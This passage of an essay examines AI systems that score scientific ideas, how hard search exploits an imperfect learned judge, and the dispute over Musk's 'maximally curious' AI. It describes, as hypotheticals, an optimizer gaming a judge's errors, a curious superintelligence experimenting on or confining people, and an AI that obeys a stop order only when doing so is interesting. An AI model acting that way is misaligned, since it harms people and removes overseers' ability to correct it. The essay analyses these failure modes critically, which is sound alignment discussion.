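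For comparison, pairs of human reviewers at academic conferences agreed 61% of the time about which of two submissions was better. The figures show that some expert taste can be learned from a few thousand people's ratings, but not that the model has better taste than a reviewer, because the reviewers had a different task, judging other people's finished papers.

It is less clear that the ratings measure what a question is worth. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the ratings record expectations. The trained model predicts novelty, feasibility and probability, but not importance. The closest measure to importance was willingness to adopt, which depended more than twice as strongly on probability as on novelty. Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for quality ratings. A search that maximised their willingness to adopt would therefore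 tend to return ideas similar to those they already had.

Models that learn from written text can also pick up its omissions. Every model in the study proposed null hypotheses, which claim that something has no effect, less often than the human authors did. The researchers suggest that this is because scientists seldom publish null results, so few appear in the training text. They conclude that AI needs "computational curiosity", a drive towards anomalies and contradictions. But a drive towards anomalies is close to AutoDiscovery's reward for surprise, which does not guard against faulty experiments.

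They also distinguish between copying experts' present taste, which their model does to some extent, and copying the process by which scientists change their minds about what matters as they argue with one another and react to results. Relying on a model trained on this year's ratings would keep the field's opinions where they are this year.

### Searching hard against an imperfect judge

Zhang and colleagues quote Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", as a reason to abandon hand-written formulas. But a language model's judgments are also a measure, so the same problem can arise when a search optimizes for them.

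How much damage this does depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Suppose the true worth of ideas and the judge's scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.35 between them. If the search generates ten ideas and keeps the highest-scoring one, that idea is on average 0.54 standard deviations better than a typical one. If it generates 1,000, the chosen idea is on average 1.13 standard deviations better. A weak judge is still useful here, and searching harder still helps, although a perfect judge would find ideas nearly three times as far above average.

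Suppose one idea in 10,000 is worthless but gets a higher rating from the judge than any good idea can. It might use the right vocabulary or make a claim too vague to look improbable.

| Ideas generated | Chance that the winner is a worthless one |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

Testing the judge on a few hundred ordinary ideas would probably not reveal this flaw, since the sample would be unlikely to include such an idea. The accuracy that Bao and colleagues report has this limitation, because the hypotheses in their test came from models that were not optimized to score well with the trained judge.

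OMNI's *Crafter* test gave the agent little chance to exploit the model that judged which tasks were interesting, because the list of tasks was fixed and the agent could not reword them. OMNI-EPIC is more vulnerable, since it generates its tasks and a model decides which are interesting. Human ratings of AutoDiscovery's hypotheses suggested that a model's opinion of what is interesting may add little anyway.

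A designer can reduce the danger by generating fewer candidates, or by asking people to rate the top-scoring candidates and retraining the judge on their answers. Either way, the judgement still comes from people, and the objective is only a temporary record of it.

### A maximally curious AI

The same difficulty arises in a dispute about whether curiosity could be the main goal of a very powerful AI. In July 2023 Elon Musk, who had just founded the AI company xAI, said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". According to Shin (2023), *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, Musk reasoned that a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than a universe without it. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

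The writer Scott Alexander replied within days in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He shared Musk's unease about imposing one group's morality but rejected the plan. His first objection is that being interesting does not keep anyone safe. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their research usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or keep some people miserable as a control group. It might also scan everyone once and study simulations from then on.

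The second objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal. Developers could reward an AI for behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity are satisfied better by something boring, such as random noise, than by anything people care about.

Rewarding information gain or learning progress would remove the noisy-TV trap, but an agent could then earn reward by learning tables of random entries. Each entry yields 4 bits whether or not anyone is alive to read it, and a machine could print new tables far more easily than it could look after people.

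The fix for noise also weakens Musk's argument, because these rewards fade once there is nothing left to learn. An AI governed by one of them would lose interest in people as it came to understand them. Alexander gives the example of scientists who built colonies of healthy, contented rats to see what would happen, then went back to other experiments once they knew.

Musk's best answer is that humanity keeps changing. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Musk said that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how people develop, and that destroying them would gain it only a tiny number of extra, identical robots. Patel replied that humans might not be the most interesting thing an AI could make from the same matter, and that it could build a million different kinds of robot. Musk said the plan offered probabilities, not certainty, and that it was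 better to try than not to.

Given Patel's objection, the argument has to show that people are more interesting than any other use of the same resources, and not only more interesting than rocks, which is easy to accept. An agent that maximises a reward would compare all of these uses. Even if people were the most interesting, the AI would have reason to preserve and observe them, but no particular reason to let them live as they wish. Musk appears to accept part of this. In an October 2026 interview that the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published in translation, he still named truth-seeking and curiosity as the main principles, but compared people's future position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

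A goal of truth-seeking has a similar problem. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that happy, free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths.

Musk could reply that he means human curiosity, and that people find random tables boring. The forum post *Maximal curiousity is not useful* considers this version and notes that people are far more curious about gossip than about the number of valence electrons in carbon, although the second fact is much more fundamental. To reproduce human curiosity, a developer would have to reconcile many people's preferences about ideas, turn them into a training objective and make sure the AI adopted it. The post points out that replacing "ideas" with "outcomes" in that description gives the original problem of aligning an AI with human values.

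One way to write the worth of a question as an objective would be to learn what interests people, as OMNI does, but an agent optimising hard against this imperfect judge could exploit its errors. Even a perfect model of human interest would not be enough, because people are interested in terrible things. The post observes that fiction is much more often about conflict than harmony, so an AI with people's taste in stories might have little reason to end poverty or disease.

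Alexander proposes instead to build AI that follows instructions first. If Musk then told it to be maximally curious and it began dissecting people, he could order it to stop. An AI built with curiosity as its goal would obey that order only if obeying happened to be interesting.
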